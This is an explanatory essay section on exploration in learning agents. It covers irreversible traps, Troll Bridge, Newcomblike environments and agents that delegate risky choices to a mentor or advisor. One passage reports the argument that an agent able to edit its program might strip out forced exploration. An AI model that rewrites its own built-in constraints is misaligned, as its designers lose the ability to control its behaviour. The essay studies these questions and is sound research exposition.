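The usual remedy is exploration, which means taking an action that doesn't look best in order to learn what it does. CURE's collection of new clips and the random choices in decision markets serve the same purpose. If the agent in the first example tries the other action in 1% of 10,000 rounds, it gets 100 observations. If its belief is right, each trial yields 3 less than the usual action, so it loses 300 in total, or 0.6% of its earnings. If its belief is wrong, the trials yield more than the usual action, and the agent gains 5 in every round after it switches.

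A fixed rate of exploration keeps costing money long after the agent has learned the answer. One alternative is to explore in round t with probability 1/t. This gives about ten trials in the first 10,000 rounds, and the number keeps growing without limit. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that such a schedule can miss rare opportunities. If the better action pays off only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of trials in those rounds is

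1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

however long the agent runs.

An agent can also weigh the cost of a trial against the value of the information. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the other action pays 10 and a 90% chance that it pays 2, and that one trial would settle the matter. With N rounds left, including the trial,

value of trying = 0.1 × 5 × N − 0.9 × 3 = 0.5N − 2.7.

Trying the action is worthwhile if at least six rounds remain. With 10,000 rounds left, even a 1 in 16,000 chance that it yields 10 would justify a trial.

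*Musings on Exploration* argues that this is the right reason to explore. Forced random exploration lowers the agent's expected reward according to its own beliefs, so an agent that can edit its program might remove it. In the comments, one reader replies that an agent that recognized the benefits of exploration would keep it. Another notes that calculating the exact best balance between exploration and exploitation is often intractable. Thompson sampling needs less computation. The agent draws one possible environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. In the example, it would start by trying the other action about 10% of the time.

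AIXI already weighs the value of information, and this doesn't overcome the bad prior. In the example, a failed trial loses one round's reward, but a deviation that leads to hell loses all future reward. A longer future therefore increases the potential loss from trying as much as the potential benefit.

### Trials that can't be undone

Some actions could do irreversible harm, so an agent can't safely test its predictions about them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment where one action gives a reward of 1 every round and the other leads to a state that gives no reward forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't safely find out, and every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al.,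 2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, and the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

If some actions can destroy an agent, an agent that explores regularly will eventually take one. If each trial has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trials. Exploring with probability 1/t at step t only delays its destruction, because the number of trials still grows without limit.

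Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a much more general result about asymptotically optimal agents, whose performance in any computable environment approaches the best possible from wherever they are. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that an action has become worthwhile. Unless the environment offers nearly maximal rewards forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to become unable to destroy itself.

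The definition of optimality hides the problem because an agent counts as optimal once it has fallen into a trap from which no policy could do better.

An agent that trusts its probabilities can still choose sensibly between risky actions, even though it can't guarantee a good result. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* gives the example of one action that leads to heaven with probability 70% and hell with probability 30%, and another that leads to each with probability 50%. The agent should take the first, which is the better choice given its beliefs.

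### When the result depends on why the agent acted

An agent that takes an action in order to explore may see a different result than if it had chosen the action deliberately. In a comment on Abram Demski's *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017), Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of an agent that defects against a partner through random exploration. The partner may forgive the defection because the agent didn't choose it deliberately.

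With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, the agent earns 3 for the accidental defection and then goes back to earning 2 per round from mutual cooperation. Based on its records, defecting appears not to reduce later payoffs. If it starts defecting deliberately, its partner stops cooperating and both earn 1. Because the agent overestimated the payoff from defecting, experience corrects the error, though possibly too late to save the partnership. Demski agrees with the objection and thinks treating conditional probabilities as basic helps somewhat, but only if the agent already understands the situation well. An agent that has to learn how the situation works must sometimes actually explore.

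The error can also be an underestimate that exploration never corrects. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems where the outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. It describes a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which to expect, so they treat the car the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks good. If a company then deploys cars that are always careful, other drivers learn to cut them off.

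In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not its particular choice. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the average payoffs are

- one-boxing: 10p
- two-boxing: 5 + 10p.

An agent that nearly always two-boxes earns about 5 and gets almost nothing when it explores one-boxing, although always one-boxing would earn 10. Its low estimate of the reward for one-boxing is accurate for exploratory one-boxing, so further exploration confirms it.

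Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind explores every action forever and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. As in the original Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that started with one-boxing and never explored could get a reward of 10 every time. If it explored, two-boxing would at first yield 15, which would lead it to switch to a policy that yields 5.

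In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional exploration can't do this, so its policy never converges. In simulations of a version with unequal payoffs, learners that favored actions with higher estimates less sharply reliably settled on the best policy, provided they reduced their randomness slowly enough. An agent may also underestimate an action's value under its normal policy if it mostly tries that action while following an unusual one.

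Bell and colleagues expect most real problems to be only partly like this. For example, much of a self-driving car's environment responds to the car's actions, regardless of its policy.

### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a decision problem designed to make exploration harm the agent. *Musings on Exploration* describes a version in which the agent gets 0.5 for staying on the near side of a bridge and 1 for crossing. But if the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

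Suppose the agent initially estimates that crossing gives a reward of 0.4. It never crosses deliberately, because staying gives more. Whenever it crosses to explore, the troll blows up the bridge, so its estimate falls toward zero. It never learns that a deliberate crossing would give a reward of 1. If its initial estimate had been 0.6, it would have crossed deliberately, received 1 and raised its estimate. Even if 1% of its later crossings were exploratory and gave no reward, crossing would still average 0.99.

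*Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair because the troll punishes randomized trials, which are one of the best ways to learn what causes what. A similar troll could defeat nearly any method of exploration. If an agent adds a bonus for the value of information, for example, the troll could blow up the bridge whenever the bonus is large. On this view, nobody should expect an agent to do well when the environment removes something it needs in order to learn.

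The essay *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results mainly to Sam Eisenstat, agrees about agents that learn only from experience. It sees nothing wrong with avoiding a fire that burns you every time, and the agent would have crossed if it had started with a higher estimate. The essay's main concern is an agent that also reasons about its own program. In that case, the initial estimate makes no difference. With the payoffs above, the argument runs as follows:

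- Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays 0.
- It also knows that staying pays 0.5, so it won't choose to cross. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, or its logic must be inconsistent.
- The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so crossing does pay 0.
- Therefore, if the agent can prove that crossing pays 0, crossing pays 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing pays 0.

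The agent therefore stays where it is, however rarely it explores. It might even cross safely many times, then discover the proof and stop crossing. In the essay's version, the agent would gain 10 from a safe crossing, but it refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion, because it is certain that crossing would lead to one.

The charge of unfairness is less convincing here, because the agent could cross and be safe. In the discussion of the essay, Demski compares the agent's reasoning to that of a chess player who rejects a move by thinking, "I'd have to be insane to play that." The player has to work out what the move does first, since it may look insane only because the player always avoids it. One commenter still finds the agent's reasoning sane, because an agent that crosses only because of a proof can't be sure that its own logic is consistent.

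Demski doesn't claim that such cases are common and sees them mainly as a test for theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently. Removing exploration and the chicken rule to avoid these cases would bring back the false proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Real people often react to the reasons behind an action, as in the example of the forgiving partner, so even outside such puzzles designers can't assume that exploratory trials show what a deliberate choice would achieve.

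### Testing promising hypotheses

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard that requires agents to test promising actions but not to choose at random. A hypothesis, in their theory, recommends an action and promises a reward. An agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its own estimates of its rewards must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average.
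- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

Suppose a hypothesis recommends an action and predicts a reward of 9, but the action actually yields 10. An agent that expects 5 has to test the hypothesis. Every test yields more than predicted, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and must raise its estimate to at least 9. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards, it must take the better action at least 80% of the time. A hypothesis that predicts 9.9 raises that minimum to 98%.

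An auction can produce this behavior. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and no hypothesis can bid more than the reward it promises or the wealth it has. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance that shrinks over time, though its total grows without limit. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money and can't be tested again until its allowance has built up. If the first hypothesis on the list promised 9 for an action that paid 2, and competed only with the usual action, the paper's example of an allowance would let it be tested only about 30 times in 10,000 rounds. Exploring 1% of the time would test it 100 times.

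Oesterheld and colleagues reject the common requirement that an agent randomize so that its average regret falls to zero. They describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that always one-boxes earns 0.75 but would have earned 1 by two-boxing on a single occasion, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always two-boxes has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimizing regret would minimize the agent's reward.

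Their agents learn to one-box in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing earns a high reward whenever the agent does it, including in tests. That result is not guaranteed in the environment that Bell and colleagues describe, where an occasional test of one-boxing earns almost nothing. A troll that treated tests as exploration could also mislead the agents. The theory covers only the reward in the current round, so it offers no protection against a test that ruins every later round.

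### Asking for help

When a trial could be disastrous, an agent can let someone who knows more choose instead. Kosoy's agent can delegate any decision to an advisor and watch what happens. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some minimum probability.

The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It repeatedly picks one according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. *Musings on Exploration* suggests that delegating could also correct an agent's false belief that an action leads to hell, since the agent would see the advisor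 take that action without harm.

Kosoy proves that the agent needs help less and less often. Making the planning horizon 10,000 times longer raises the bound on the number of delegations only tenfold and reduces the bound on average regret per round to a tenth. The proof assumes a finite number of hypotheses, situations and actions.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Mentee, defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. In a simple test environment with traps, it did better than both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

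In the real world, an agent may never see exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and have it ask for help when the current one is unlike any it has seen. They prove that its average regret and its rate of asking both approach zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. But the bound on average regret can shrink extremely slowly. Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds if situations vary along one dimension, and about four million times as many if they vary along ten.

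Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so their guarantee doesn't help with a good action that the mentor also underrates. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, but its guarantee applies only if the advisor sometimes takes the best action. With two actions, if the advisor's minimum probability of taking the best one falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the bound on the number of delegations rises almost thirtyfold.
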